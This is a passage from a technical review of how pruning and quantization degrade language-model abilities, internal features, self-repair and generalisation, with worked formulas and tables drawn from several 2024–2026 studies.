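Chance also affects the in-context learning results of Jin and colleagues. Two of their three kinds of hidden rule had only two possible labels, so guessing scores 50%. If the original model scores 80%, an allowed drop of 5% takes it to 76%, which removes 4 of its 30 points above chance, or 13%. On a closed-book test, the same allowance removes only 5% of the score above chance. However, models had to write out their answers on the open-book and overriding tests, so guessing doesn't raise those scores in the same way. Both abilities still withstood more pruning than closed-book recall, which supports the finding that copying an answer from the prompt is sturdier than recalling one.

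In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) removed layers from four models of 1.2 to 1.7 billion weights and ranked six abilities by how much each model lost. Correcting the scores for chance lowered the agreement between the four rankings from 0.92 to 0.62, on a scale from 0 to 1. One Llama model kept 76% of its uncorrected knowledge score, but this was no better than chance, because the model had started only 7 points above chance. In all four models, maths and function calling (writing a correctly formed command for another program) fell to 7% of their original level or less. The order of the other four abilities depended on the model.

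### Seven kinds of damage

The earlier studies varied the compression method, the task and the answer format together, which makes it hard to tell what caused a difference. Wang and Bagci varied them separately. They tested eight models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Phi families. They compressed the models with Wanda, SparseGPT and GPTQ, and also damaged them randomly in four ways: adding noise to the weights, zeroing weights, silencing units and removing layers. They applied all seven methods at increasing strengths until a model had less than a tenth of its ability left, and evaluated more than 1,100 damaged versions.

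The 16 tasks had 300 questions each. Ten were published tests, and the others included adding two, three or four numbers, naming capital cities, looking up a code in a list and copying a nonsense word. The models answered every question in four formats: choosing among candidate answers, writing only the answer, writing it inside JSON (a structured data format) and writing it twice, separated by a comma.

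Wang and Bagci preregistered their main predictions, recording each one, its pass mark and the analysis script before running the test. They based some of their ideas on semantic dementia, in which people lose unfamiliar knowledge before familiar knowledge and the ability to name things before the ability to recognise them. They compare language models with these patients only in what is lost and in what order, and do not suggest that the mechanisms are the same.

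To compare different kinds of damage, they fitted one formula to the scores above chance:

$$c\approx e^{-n\,h(d)}$$

The strength $h(d)$ depends on the setting $d$, such as the sparsity, and is the same for every task. The fragility $n$ belongs to one task in one format, and a typical task has a fragility of about 1. Two hypothetical tasks show how to read it:

| Strength of damage, $h$ | Task A, $n=0.5$: share kept | Task B, $n=2$: share kept |
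|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 90% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 78% | 37% |
| 1 | 61% | 14% |
| 2 | 37% | 2% |

Task B falls to 37% of its original above-chance score at a strength of 0.5, while A needs four times that strength to fall as far. If both are four-option tests on which the original model scored 85%, a strength of 0.5 leaves accuracies of 72% on A and 47% on B. Under the formula, more damage lowers the score on every task, and B always loses a larger share of its score than A. The formula fitted well for such a simple one, explaining 70–95% of the variation in the logarithm of the scores within each combination of model and damage.

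Noise and sparsity have no common scale, so to compare the fragilities measured under each, Wang and Bagci split each fragility into a part due to the task and a part due to the format, then correlated the task parts. Within a model, two kinds of random damage gave nearly the same order of tasks, with a median correlation of 0.90. Different models under the same random damage also agreed, with median correlations of 0.83 to 0.91. The median correlation of 0.875 mentioned earlier, between compression and random damage in the same model, was well above the preregistered threshold of 0.7.

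The shared order is clear for kinds of question, even without the extreme tasks that could produce a high correlation by themselves. With the three sturdiest tasks and the most fragile one removed, the correlation under compression was still 0.73, while randomly shuffled task labels rarely gave more than 0.18. The order is much less clear for individual questions. Correlations between two kinds of damage were mostly around 0.2 to 0.3, and agreement narrowly missed its pass mark. Two runs of the same damage agreed only slightly better.

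### What predicts the order

The best predictor of how early a task fails under compression is how much more probability the original model gives the right answer than the wrong ones. Wang and Bagci measured this margin as the average gap in log-probability between the correct answer and the most likely wrong one. Tasks with smaller margins failed earlier in every model, and the margin explained a median of 63% of the differences between tasks. Dutta and colleagues had found the same pattern in individual answers, where compression reversed the ones with small margins.

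A short argument explains why margin and fragility should be related. An answer survives as long as its margin exceeds the disturbance that the damage adds, so the share kept depends only on the ratio of the typical margin $\mu$ to the size of the disturbance $\sigma$. The fitted formula also requires the logarithm of that share to be a task number times a damage number. Only a power of the ratio satisfies both conditions:

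$$-\ln c=F\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right)=n\,h\quad\Rightarrow\quad n\propto\mu^{-\beta},\qquad h\propto\sigma^{\beta}$$

The median estimate of $\beta$ across the eight models was 1.95, close to the value of 2 expected if damage grows with the variance of the disturbance. With $\beta=2$, halving the margin makes a task four times as fragile, which is the difference between tasks A and B. But the estimates ranged from 0.74 to 3.07, and Wang and Bagci derived the rule after seeing the data.

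The margin was a better predictor than the original model's accuracy in six of seven models, so it measures more than difficulty. It also helps explain why studies of fact recall disagree. Capitals of well-known countries had some of the largest margins and were among the last things the models lost. MMLU's questions on history, geography and similar subjects had middling margins and were more fragile than the average task. Fact recall can therefore be lost early or late, depending on which facts a study tests.

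*Answer frequency.* Within a task, compressed models lost facts with rare answers first. Wang and Bagci counted how often answers appear in Dolma, an open collection of 2.6 trillion tokens, as a stand-in for the models' undisclosed training data. They considered only facts that the original model knew. For capitals, the median correlation between a fact's survival and the number of texts mentioning both country and capital was 0.42. For science questions, the correlation between survival and the answer's frequency was 0.38. When the model only had to look up a code in the prompt, the correlation was 0.08, as expected if frequency matters for stored facts. The new mistakes also tended towards common answers, which is relevant to whether compressed models become dogmatic.

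Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) seem to have found the reverse in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*. When they compressed three models with 11 methods, knowledge about popular people and things declined proportionally more than knowledge about obscure ones. But they grouped questions by the popularity of their subject, and a question about an obscure village can have a very common answer, such as "France". In Wang and Bagci's capitals test, the frequency of the capital predicted whether a fact survived, even among equally common countries, while the frequency of the country had no consistent effect among equally common capitals.

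Wu and colleagues also included questions that the original model may have answered correctly by luck. Suppose the model gets 54% of popular questions and 10% of obscure ones right, and 4 percentage points of each score come from a common default answer that it would give without knowing the fact. If compression removes half of the facts it knows in each group, the scores fall to 29% and 7%. The popular group then keeps 54% of its original score and the obscure group 70%, although both lost the same share of facts. Wang and Bagci offer this kind of explanation but did not reanalyse Wu and colleagues' data, so it remains a hypothesis.

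Compressed models fail sooner when they have to write more and write it more exactly. Under the three compression methods, writing the bare answer was 1.4 times as fragile as choosing it, writing it in JSON 2.1 times, and writing it twice 6.5 times. Much of this added fragility comes from failing to follow the required format. At intermediate damage, 83% of the errors in the write-it-twice task broke the format, and 79% of those still contained the correct answer. In function calling, about two thirds of the new errors were also format errors, and most of those still named the right function and arguments.

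Format is also the least settled of the three predictors. JSON doesn't fail before writing an answer twice, even though it has more template to reproduce. Four preregistered attempts to explain the order from the original model's probabilities fell short. The result of another test depended on the chance level assigned to tasks where a model writes "yes" or an option letter. When Wang and Bagci set chance to zero for all written answers, choosing held up better than writing in only five of the eight models, short of the seven they had required. The shared order of tasks remained after this change.

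Of the three predictors, question format made the largest difference to the share of ability kept across all the damage. The easiest and hardest formats differed by 42 points, tasks with the largest and smallest margins by 33, and common and rare answers by 17. The format of a question can therefore matter more than which ability it tests.

### Recalculating published rankings

Wang and Bagci then re-examined 20 published studies of damaged language models. Thirteen ranked tasks by fragility and reported enough data to recalculate the rankings. When Wang and Bagci corrected for chance or compared tasks in the same format, the differences between tasks shrank, disappeared or reversed in nine of the 13 studies.

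One of the nine came from Marchisio and colleagues, who had reported that quantization reduced maths performance most. That difference disappeared in three of five settings. Another study had found that 3-bit models lose more on GSM8K, a maths test, than on MMLU. After correction, the loss on GSM8K was still larger at all three model sizes, though only slightly at two. The losses on GSM8K and MMLU were 42% and 38% with 7 billion weights, 34% and 17% with 13 billion, and 14% and 10% with 70 billion.

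Only one of the four outright reversals that Wang and Bagci highlight involves compression, in this case layer removal. Of the others, one involved overlong prompts and two involved hardware errors. The layer-removal study found the reversal only in models with 13 billion weights, where summaries lost 25–39% of their quality while yes-or-no questions lost 55–61% of their score above chance. In the 7-billion-weight models, generated summaries had collapsed.

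Two rankings held up when the format stayed the same. In one, removing 20% of a model's layers cut its GSM8K score from 50.0% to 10.6%, while its MMLU score held steady even when it had to write out its reasoning. In the other, models failed harder maths problems before easier ones. This is some evidence that multi-step maths is more fragile than knowledge, as von Rad and colleagues concluded, but the difference is often much smaller than uncorrected scores suggest. The audit did not cover the von Rad study, or those by Jin and colleagues and Namburi and colleagues.

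### Forecasting what a compressed model will keep

If tasks fail in a stable order, a developer should be able to predict a model's losses without running every test. Wang and Bagci measured each task's fragility under random damage. For each compressed version, they then estimated the strength of the damage, $\hat h$, from four tasks chosen in advance: two tests of everyday reasoning, a set of elementary science questions and copying a nonsense word. The forecast for each of the other 12 tasks is

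$$\text{accuracy}=\kappa+(a_0-\kappa)\,e^{-n\hat h}$$

Suppose the strength estimated from the four tasks is 0.5. For a four-option task with a fragility of 2 and an original accuracy of 85%, the forecast is 25 + 60 × 0.37, or 47%. If we assumed a uniform decline, with a fragility of 1 for every task, the forecast would be 61%.

The forecasts had a median error of 11 to 12 percentage points, compared with 20 to 21 points for forecasts that assumed a uniform decline. They were more accurate for all 23 combinations of model and compression method. Forecasts that used fragilities from other model families did nearly as well, with an error of about 12 points, so a developer may not need to damage the model at random first. The forecasts missed the preregistered target of 10 points, but two runs of the same random damage also differed by about 12 points, which leaves little room for improvement.

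An error of that size is far too large to confirm that a model has lost less than 2 points, so the forecasts are more useful for deciding which abilities to test. They cover only versions that had lost between 10% and 90% of their above-chance score on the typical task, which is more than a good 4-bit model loses. Among versions that kept at least 85% of their ability, the fragilities still predicted the order of the losses moderately well, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.65.

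Similarly, facts that survived random damage tended to survive compression, with median correlations of 0.69 for Wanda, 0.71 for SparseGPT and 0.58 for GPTQ. Answer frequency alone was a weaker predictor, with correlations of 0.23 to 0.37.

These methods still need questions with known answers. Wang and Bagci tried to predict the losses from broken templates, perplexity and KL divergence, which can be measured without known answers. Broken templates worked best but explained only 38% of the variation in losses for a model left out of the fit. The other two did worse than assuming the average loss every time.

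### Where the order fails

Under GPTQ, different models lost tasks in different orders, although each model's losses followed its own random-damage order reasonably well, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.90. The median correlation between models was 0.095, well below the pass mark of 0.6, compared with 0.92 for Wanda and 0.93 for SparseGPT. The GPTQ figure is rough because only six pairs of models had enough data. It is also hard to reconcile with the forecasts, where fragilities borrowed from other models worked as well for GPTQ as for Wanda. Those forecasts covered only 12 GPTQ versions, so neither result is secure.

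Tasks with long answers did not follow the order either. Wang and Bagci tested step-by-step maths, code, instruction following and function calling in four models, under noise and under Wanda. The prediction required 12 of the 16 combinations of task and model to keep roughly the same position under both, but only 10 did. Step-by-step maths was more fragile under Wanda in three of the four models. Instruction following was always in the sturdiest quarter of tasks. In the layer-pruned models of Dhoka and colleagues, it was on average the least damaged of the six abilities after correction. The larger losses that von Rad and colleagues reported came from a different test.

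*Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also found no fixed order. The study compared maths, code and question answering in 12 models of 0.6 to 32 billion weights, after pruning 30% of the weights and after rounding to 4 bits. The ability that suffered most differed between model series. This does not directly contradict the shared order, because the study measured prediction loss on reference answers, which can rise without the model's final answers changing. Maths and code also resemble the long tasks for which Wang and Bagci found no stable position in the order.

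As a model is pruned, some parts of a long answer can fail before others. Zhang, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?*, pruned models that control household devices and then fine-tuned them. Specific details of a command degraded before its general intent. For example, such a model might still try to switch on a light but pick the wrong one. A single score for the whole command would not show that difference.

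The evidence for a shared order comes from eight models, all from 2024 and none with more than 32 billion weights. Kimi K3 has nearly 90 times as many weights as the largest of them. Within the Qwen family, agreement between kinds of random damage fell from 0.96 at 1.5 billion weights to 0.76 at 14 billion, then rose to 0.84 at 32 billion, so there is no clear trend to extend to larger models.

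## Damage inside the network and the effect of model size

Test scores show which abilities a compressed model has lost, but little about what went wrong inside it. Studies of the network's internals have found changes that don't show up in test scores, partly because undamaged parts can make up for damaged ones. How well they make up for the damage seems to depend on the size of the model.

### Tracking features with a fixed dictionary

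For each token, every layer of a language model produces a list of numbers. Any one of these numbers usually plays a part in many unrelated things, so researchers translate the list into more meaningful units with a sparse autoencoder. This is a small separate network that learns a large dictionary of features, each of which is a direction in the space of possible lists. It approximates any list $h$ as a weighted sum of a few of them:

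$$h\approx b+\sum_j z_j d_j$$

Here $d_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, $z_j$ is how strongly the feature is active on the token, and $b$ is a constant. One feature might be active on French text and another on dates. The autoencoder is called "sparse" because nearly all features are inactive on any given token.

Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, took a published dictionary of 16,384 features for a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion weights. Duan ran the original model and several rounded copies on the same 500,000 tokens and read all of them with the same dictionary, so any difference had to come from the rounding. For each feature, Duan then calculated the correlation between its activations in the original, $x$, and in the rounded copy, $y$:

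$$c_j=\frac{\operatorname{cov}(x,y)}{\sigma_x\,\sigma_y}$$

The covariance on top is large when both are high on the same tokens. Dividing by the two standard deviations, $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_y$, puts the result on a scale from −1 to 1. A feature survives if the correlation is above 0.9. Between 0.5 and 0.9 it counts as degraded, and below 0.5 as damaged. A made-up feature on five tokens shows what these bands mean:

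| | Activation on five tokens | Correlation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0, 0, 0, 4, 6 | – | – |
| Half as strong throughout | 0, 0, 0, 2, 3 | 1.00 | Survived |
| Active on one wrong token | 0, 2, 0, 4, 4 | 0.88 | Degraded |
| Strongly active on a wrong token | 4, 0, 0, 4, 2 | 0.35 | Damaged |

As the second row shows, correlation does not depend on overall strength. A feature could lose half its strength and still count as intact, even though later layers would receive a weaker signal.

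These are the results for the 7,144 features that were active on more than one token in 1,000:

| Bits per weight | Change in perplexity | Survived | Degraded | Damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +2.6% | 99.1% | 0.9% | 0% |
| 7 | −5.6% | 81.3% | 18.7% | 0% |
| 6 | +4.0% | 51.3% | 48.7% | 0% |
| 5 | +17.7% | 27.7% | 66.4% | 5.9% |
| 4 | +46.1% | 12.4% | 32.9% | 54.7% |

At 7 bits, perplexity improved while almost a fifth of the features degraded. Perplexity improved in all five random samples of text that Duan tried. With a longer context, it also improved at 6 bits, by 3.5%, although only about half the features survived.

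I don't think this shows that rounding made the model better. The original already predicted the test text badly, with a perplexity of 458 in the main test and 46 with the longer context, so a small disturbance might help by accident. The survival rates also depend on the cut-off. In Pythia-70M, a much smaller model, 62% of features survived at 6 bits with a cut-off of 0.9, but 80% would have survived with a cut-off of 0.8 and 44% with 0.95. Duan used plain rounding with one step size for each of a layer's outputs, which is cruder than most 4-bit formats in use, and did not test whether the degraded features affected the model's behaviour. The clearest consequence is for people who study or monitor a model through its features, because a feature identified in the original may mean something different in the compressed copy.

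Practically every feature lost to rounding was also lost to pruning. Duan removed the smallest 16% of Gemma's weights, which raised perplexity about as much as 6-bit rounding, and compared the features lost under each treatment. Pruning removed 61.4% of features and rounding removed 48.7%. The overlap (features in both sets divided by features in either) was 0.79, close to the maximum possible for sets of those sizes. Two unrelated sets of the same sizes would give about 0.37. Wang and Bagci had found something similar in model behavior, with different kinds of damage removing abilities in much the same order.

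### Rare features and rare facts

Duan found that features that were active more often were, if anything, more likely to degrade, even though compressed models tend to lose facts with rare answers first. The best single predictor of survival was peak activation, the highest value a feature reached on any token in the original model. At 6 bits, 5% of the Gemma features in the quarter with the lowest peaks survived, compared with 92% of those in the quarter with the highest.

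Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, report a much larger advantage for rare features. They pruned three models of 1 to 2 billion weights, trained a new dictionary on each pruned model and looked for features that pointed in nearly the same direction as one in the original model's dictionary. After magnitude pruning removed 30% of the weights of Gemma 3 1B, 76.0% of the rarest fifth of features had a match, compared with 14.6% of the most frequently active fifth. Borobia and colleagues suggest that frequent features are easier to disrupt because they rely on weights they share with many other features.

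Part of this advantage may come from the way the dictionaries were trained. When the researchers trained two dictionaries on the same model from different random starting points, only 1–4% of the features matched. The match rate was 50–80% when they compared dictionaries for the original model and a lightly pruned copy. A pruned copy cannot be more similar to the original than an identical model would be, so the higher figure probably means that the two dictionaries started from the same random numbers. A rarely active feature gets few updates in training and may stay close to where it started, so it would match regardless of how pruning had changed the model. This can't be the whole explanation, because the match rate for the rarest fifth fell to 22.5% at 50% sparsity. But Duan's fixed dictionary avoids the problem, so it is safer to conclude only that rare features are no more fragile than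 common ones.

This result seems to conflict with the finding that rare facts are lost first. One possible explanation is that even the rarest features Duan studied are far more common than rare facts. Duan left out the 9,240 features active on at most one token in 1,000, and an obscure painter's birthplace comes up far less often than that.

A compressed model can also keep a feature but lose a fact that depends on it. Its feature for Australian places could survive, for example, while the later step from "capital of Australia" to "Canberra" fails. Activations in a middle layer can look normal even when the model no longer works. When Borobia and colleagues used Wanda to remove half the weights of Gemma 3 1B, perplexity rose from 64 to about 34,000. Yet a published dictionary for the original model still accounted for 97.6% of the variation in the pruned model's activations, down from 98.9%.

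I think the most plausible explanation is that strength matters more than rarity. Duan's weakest features degraded first, and in Wang and Bagci's experiments the tasks where the right answer had the narrowest lead failed first. A rare feature can still have a high peak, while a rarely seen fact may have only a narrow lead over a more common answer. None of these studies traced particular facts to the features they depend on to check whether the two fail together.

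Borobia and colleagues tested whether features that survive pruning matter more to the model's output. They switched off one feature at a time and measured the KL divergence from the original output. In the unpruned Gemma 3 1B, the divergence averaged 0.695 for features that survived pruning and 0.696 for those that didn't. They conclude that survival doesn't predict importance, but 0.7 is an implausibly large effect for one feature out of 9,216. The test also replaced the model's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction, which missed 37% of their variation. Most of the measured change may have come from that replacement, which would hide any difference between the features.

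### Weakened signals and broken computation

Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*, followed individual facts through the network, though without a dictionary of features. They used GPTQ to round four models of 7 to 9 billion weights and had them complete sentences such as "The capital of France is". At 4 bits, Llama 3.1 8B got 27% of the facts wrong that its original had completed correctly, and the other three models about 12%. (These figures leave out any facts that changed from wrong to right.)

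In most of the 4-bit errors, the right answer was still among the model's top five. Zhou and colleagues converted the state of each layer directly into a prediction and found that the right answer emerged in the middle and later layers, but more weakly than in the original, until another word overtook it. They call this signal degradation. At 2 bits, the models failed on every fact, and in a different way that Zhou and colleagues call computation collapse. The right answer ranked in the thousands and never emerged at any layer, and the models produced common tokens such as "the" or a full stop.

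To test whether the 4-bit and 2-bit models fail in different ways, the researchers copied the original model's internal state at the end of the subject's name into the early layers of each rounded model. This substantially raised the probability of the right answer in the 4-bit model, so its later layers still worked when the earlier layers supplied the right information. It did not raise the probability in the 2-bit model. Many units in these networks have a gate whose sign sets whether the unit is active or suppressed, and 2-bit rounding reversed the sign of more than 30% of the gates. The overlap between the most active 1% of units in the 2-bit model and those in the original was only about 0.1.

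The two kinds of failure also responded differently to repair. For the 4-bit models, Zhou and colleagues first kept the most sensitive weights at higher precision. In Llama and Mistral these were the first two layers, and keeping them at higher precision raised the average to 4.25 bits. This alone recovered 34–68% of the lost facts, depending on the model. They then amplified the most confident prediction from any layer, which brought the total to 64–81%. The tests covered only facts that the 4-bit models had lost, so they don't show whether amplification spoils other answers.

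At 2 bits, neither this nor a more elaborate low-rank correction worked. Rounding only the first two layers of Llama to 2 bits and leaving the other 30 at 16 bits cut accuracy from 100% to 42%, even on facts that had survived 4-bit rounding. Zhou and colleagues conclude that a collapsed model needs retraining. They also stress that the two failures aren't tied to particular bit-widths, and that a better method can avoid much of the collapse at 2 bits.

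### Protecting the weights a task depends on

Xiao, Sung and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Circuit Quantization*, found that keeping about 0.35% of the weights at 16 bits preserves much of what a model otherwise loses at 2 bits. The remedy requires no retraining. It first makes a trial rounding of the whole model to see how far each weight would move, and then gives each weight the score

$$\text{score}_{ij}=\lvert W_{ij}\rvert\cdot\left\lvert\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}}\right\rvert\cdot\left\lvert W^{\text{rounded}}_{ij}-W_{ij}\right\rvert$$

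The last two factors estimate how much the loss $L$ on examples of the task would change if this weight were rounded. The first factor raises the scores of large weights, which prevents the method from missing an important weight just because the trial rounding happened to leave it almost unchanged. The highest-scoring weights stay at 16 bits, and GPTQ rounds the rest. Storing the values and positions of the protected weights raises the average by about 0.1 bits per weight.

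Unlike the scores behind Wanda and GPTQ, this one uses the loss at the end of the network, so it reflects whether later layers depend on a weight. It also takes the absolute value of the gradient on each example before averaging, because gradients with opposite signs would otherwise cancel and make an important weight look unimportant. At 2 bits, ranking weights by the average gradient gave 34.2% on the MMLU exam questions, ranking them by the average absolute gradient gave 42.7%, and ranking them by the full score gave 49.2%.

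These results are for the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 chat model. SliM-LLM, the strongest competing method tested, gives more bits to important groups of weights. The share kept on MMLU is calculated from only the part of the score above the 25% expected from guessing.

| Version | Average bits | MMLU | Share kept | GSM8K (maths) | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16 | 66.5% | – | 73.5% | – |
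| GPTQ | 2.0 | 26.8% | 4% | 2.9% | 4% |
| SliM-LLM | 2.1 | 34.8% | 24% | 20.1% | 27% |
| Task-Circuit Quantization | 2.1 | 49.2% | 58% | 36.1% | 49% |
| SliM-LLM | 3.1 | 62.0% | 89% | 66.2% | 90% |
| Task-Circuit Quantization | 3.1 | 63.3% | 92% | 67.1% | 91% |

Task-Circuit Quantization improves on other methods by a large margin at 2 bits, though the model still loses about half its ability. At 3 bits the improvement is only about a point. On a test of turning questions into database queries, Task-Circuit Quantization scored 21.9% at 2 bits, while every other method scored close to zero. The uncompressed model scored 67.6%.

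Much of the benefit of protecting weights comes from choosing them with examples that resemble the intended use. On the humanities part of MMLU, the original model scored 63.4%. The 2-bit model scored 48.0% when Xiao and colleagues chose the protected weights using humanities questions, 37.6% when they used science questions, and 31.2% when they used Wikipedia text.

Plain GPTQ also became more sensitive to its calibration text at low precision. Calibrating on maths problems instead of web pages raised its GSM8K score from 62.6% to 65.0% at 4 bits, and from 17.5% to 52.0% at 3 bits. The small effects of calibration text that Williams and Aletras found for quantization therefore may not hold below 4 bits.

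### How undamaged parts make up for damage

A model's output can also hold up after damage because other parts of the network compensate, which researchers call self-repair. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) measured self-repair in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, using a simple name-retrieval task. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Attention heads called retrieval heads find the right name earlier in the sentence and raise its score. Others, called copy-suppression heads, lower the score of a name the model is already about to produce.

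The measure of success is the margin, the score of the right name minus the score of the wrong one. These scores are logits, the raw values that the model converts into probabilities. A fall of 0.5 in the margin divides the odds in favour of "Mary" by about 1.65. Gupta and colleagues damaged the retrieval heads and split the result into parts:

$$H=D-R-B-N$$

- $H$ is the harm, or how far the margin falls at the output.
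- $D$ is the deficit, the direct contribution to the margin that the damaged heads no longer make.
- $R$ is the release of suppression. The copy-suppression heads respond to the retrieved name, so when less of it arrives they subtract less.
- $B$ is the backup response, the net change in what all the other heads and layers contribute.
- $N$ is the effect of the final normalisation, which rescales the network's totals before it computes the scores.

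If nothing else in the network responded, $R$, $B$ and $N$ would be zero and the whole deficit would reach the output.

Gupta and colleagues tested six Pythia models, a family trained on the same text in the same order. For the main comparison they switched off enough retrieval heads to create a deficit of 0.5 in each model. With 410 million weights, the rest of the network supplied about 0.55 of repair, so the margin ended slightly higher than before the damage. With 12 billion weights, about 0.38 of the 0.5 reached the output. A second experiment on new sentences, with deficits of about 0.8, shows the sizes in between:

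| Weights | Deficit $D$ | Release $R$ | Backup $B$ | Normalisation $N$ | Harm $H$ | Share of deficit left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.12 | −0.07 | −8% |
| 1 billion | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.02 | 0.05 | −0.23 | −28% |
| 1.4 billion | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.03 | −0.03 | −4% |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 54% |
| 6.9 billion | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.56 | 68% |
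| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.58 | 68% |

Repair drops sharply between 1.4 and 2.8 billion weights rather than weakening steadily. In the smallest model, repair comes mostly from released suppression, and in the next two it comes mostly from backup. This is partly because the smallest model normally applies about 1.1 of suppression, which leaves plenty to release, while the largest applies only 0.2. The largest model still has useful backup, since the harm rose by another 0.30 when the researchers stopped selected heads from responding. It is hard to know how much of the pattern is due to size, because there was only one trained model at each size.

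Gupta and colleagues also rounded the retrieval heads' weights to 4 bits, because switching heads off is not compression. In one test on the smallest model, they deliberately used a poorly chosen grid to create enough damage to study. The direct contribution of the ten rounded heads fell by 1.70, but the margin fell by only 0.54. To compare model sizes, they used a grid that minimised rounding error. The share of the deficit that reached the output rose from 55% in the smallest Pythia model to 91% in the largest, with some variation in between. In OPT, another model family, it rose from 41% at 125 million weights to 98% at 6.7 billion. Pruning gave less consistent results. Repair declined with size when the researchers selected cases in which pruning happened to hit many of the main retrieval heads, but it showed no steady trend under random pruning.

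These measurements cover one small circuit, and the comparisons between sizes use models from 2022 and 2023. The rounding tests left the rest of the network at full precision, including the copy-suppression heads that repair some of the damage, whereas ordinary quantization rounds those too. The practical harm was also small. The 12-billion-weight model normally has a margin of about 4.3, or odds of roughly 75 to 1 for the right name. Losing 0.38 lowers the odds to about 51 to 1, and the model still answers "Mary".

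### Whether larger models lose more

Gupta and colleagues conclude that compression which is nearly harmless in a small model can be costly in a large one. Results for whole models mostly point the other way at 4 bits. Cheng and colleagues rounded 14 models with a simple method that uses one step size for each row of weights, and measured the increase in prediction loss on worked solutions to maths problems. For the Qwen3 family:

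| Weights | Increase in loss at 4 bits | Increase in loss at 3 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.56 | 8.83 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.40 | 9.53 |
| 4 billion | 0.13 | 10.73 |
| 8 billion | 0.28 | 12.86 |
| 14 billion | 0.09 | 9.30 |

At 4 bits, perplexity rises to 1.75 times its original level in the smallest Qwen3 model and 1.09 times in the largest. The increase clearly tends to shrink with size, although the 8-billion-weight model is an exception. In Gemma 3, too, the increase in loss falls from 1.99 at 270 million weights to 0.33 at 27 billion. Size is far from the only influence. Loss rose by 1.58 in Muse, a 30-billion-weight model, nearly three times as much as in the smallest Qwen3. The effect of size was less regular with pruning. When 30% of the weights were removed, Gemma 3's loss rose by 0.68 at 12 billion weights and by 4.04 at 27 billion.

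The 4-bit results don't contradict the findings on self-repair, because the two studies measure different things. Cheng and colleagues measured the final loss after rounding the whole model. Gupta and colleagues made the damage about equal at every size and measured how much of it reached the output. The final harm depends on both:

$$\text{harm}=\text{deficit}\times\text{share left after repair}$$

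Suppose 4-bit rounding causes a deficit of 1.0 in a small model and 0.2 in a large one. If the shares left unrepaired are those Gupta and colleagues found for Pythia, 55% and 91%, the harm would be 0.55 in the small model and 0.18 in the large one. The large model would be harmed less even though it repairs less of its deficit.

The deficits in that example are invented, but careful 4-bit rounding may do little damage in some of the larger models. Gupta and colleagues could not reach a deficit of 0.5 in the 2.8-billion-weight Pythia, even by rounding 170 heads. Settling the matter would require measuring the deficit from ordinary 4-bit rounding at every size, in the same models and on the same task.

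At 3 bits, size did not protect the Qwen3 models. On maths, the loss rose by 4.7 or more in 13 of the 14 models, and an increase of about 9 multiplies perplexity by thousands. The exception was OLMo-3-32B, whose loss rose by only 0.68, compared with 4.70 for the 7-billion-weight version. The large increases look like the computation collapse that Zhou and colleagues describe, although Cheng and colleagues did not examine the models' internals in the same way.

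Such a collapse depends on the method as well as the number of bits, and with a better method larger models can again lose less than smaller ones. With Task-Circuit Quantization at 2.1 bits, the 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model kept 64% of its above-chance MMLU score, and the 32-billion-weight model kept 83%. The compressed larger model scored 72.5%, close to the smaller model's 73.9% at 16 bits, and its weights would take up about 8 gigabytes, compared with 14 for the smaller model at 16 bits.

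## Whether compression helps or harms generalisation

A smaller network has less room to memorise its training data, so compression might improve its performance on new data even while removing facts and weakening features. Statistical theory makes this idea precise, and in several experiments pruned networks have outperformed the original networks. It is less clear that compressing a finished model brings the same benefit.

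### Why a short description limits overfitting

A network's training error is the share of training examples it gets wrong. It usually understates the error on new examples, because training fits the weights to the training examples. The more networks there are to choose from, the easier it is to find one that fits by luck. The Occam bound puts an upper limit on the gap between the two errors, and this limit grows with the number of bits needed to describe the chosen network.

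For a single network fixed in advance, the chance that its error on $n$ independent examples understates its true error by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Training picks from many networks, so the bound divides a total failure probability $\delta$ among them. A network with a description of $L$ bits gets a share of $\delta\cdot2^{-L}$, and the shares add up to no more than $\delta$ as long as no complete description is also the beginning of another. Setting $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$ equal to the share and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives the penalty. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

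$$\text{true error}\le\text{training error}+\sqrt{\frac{L\ln2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With a million examples, $\delta=0.05$ and a training error of 5%, the limits are:

| Description length, $L$ | Penalty | Highest true error the bound allows |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 bits | 0.08 | 13% |
| 200,000 bits | 0.26 | 31% |
| 2,000,000 bits | 0.83 | 88% |

The last limit rules out almost nothing, and 2 million bits stores only a million weights at 2 bits each. A model with a billion weights at 4 bits each takes 4 billion bits. Keeping its penalty to 0.1 would require about 139 billion independent examples.

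The coding scheme has to be fixed before training. Otherwise, anyone could assign the finished network a one-bit description and get an excellent guarantee.

The strongest theoretical argument for compression is that a network with a short enough description can't have memorised much, so if it still fits its training data, it must have found regularities that also hold for new data from the same source. In bounds on test error based on this argument, the penalty added to the training error grows roughly with the square root of the description's length. If rounding cuts a network from 16 bits per weight to 4 and its training error stays the same, the penalty halves.

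### Guarantees for language models

For a long time these bounds were useless for language models, because the penalty was so large that random guessing would have met them. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2024) gave the first bounds that random guessing would not meet, for language models with up to about 800 million weights.

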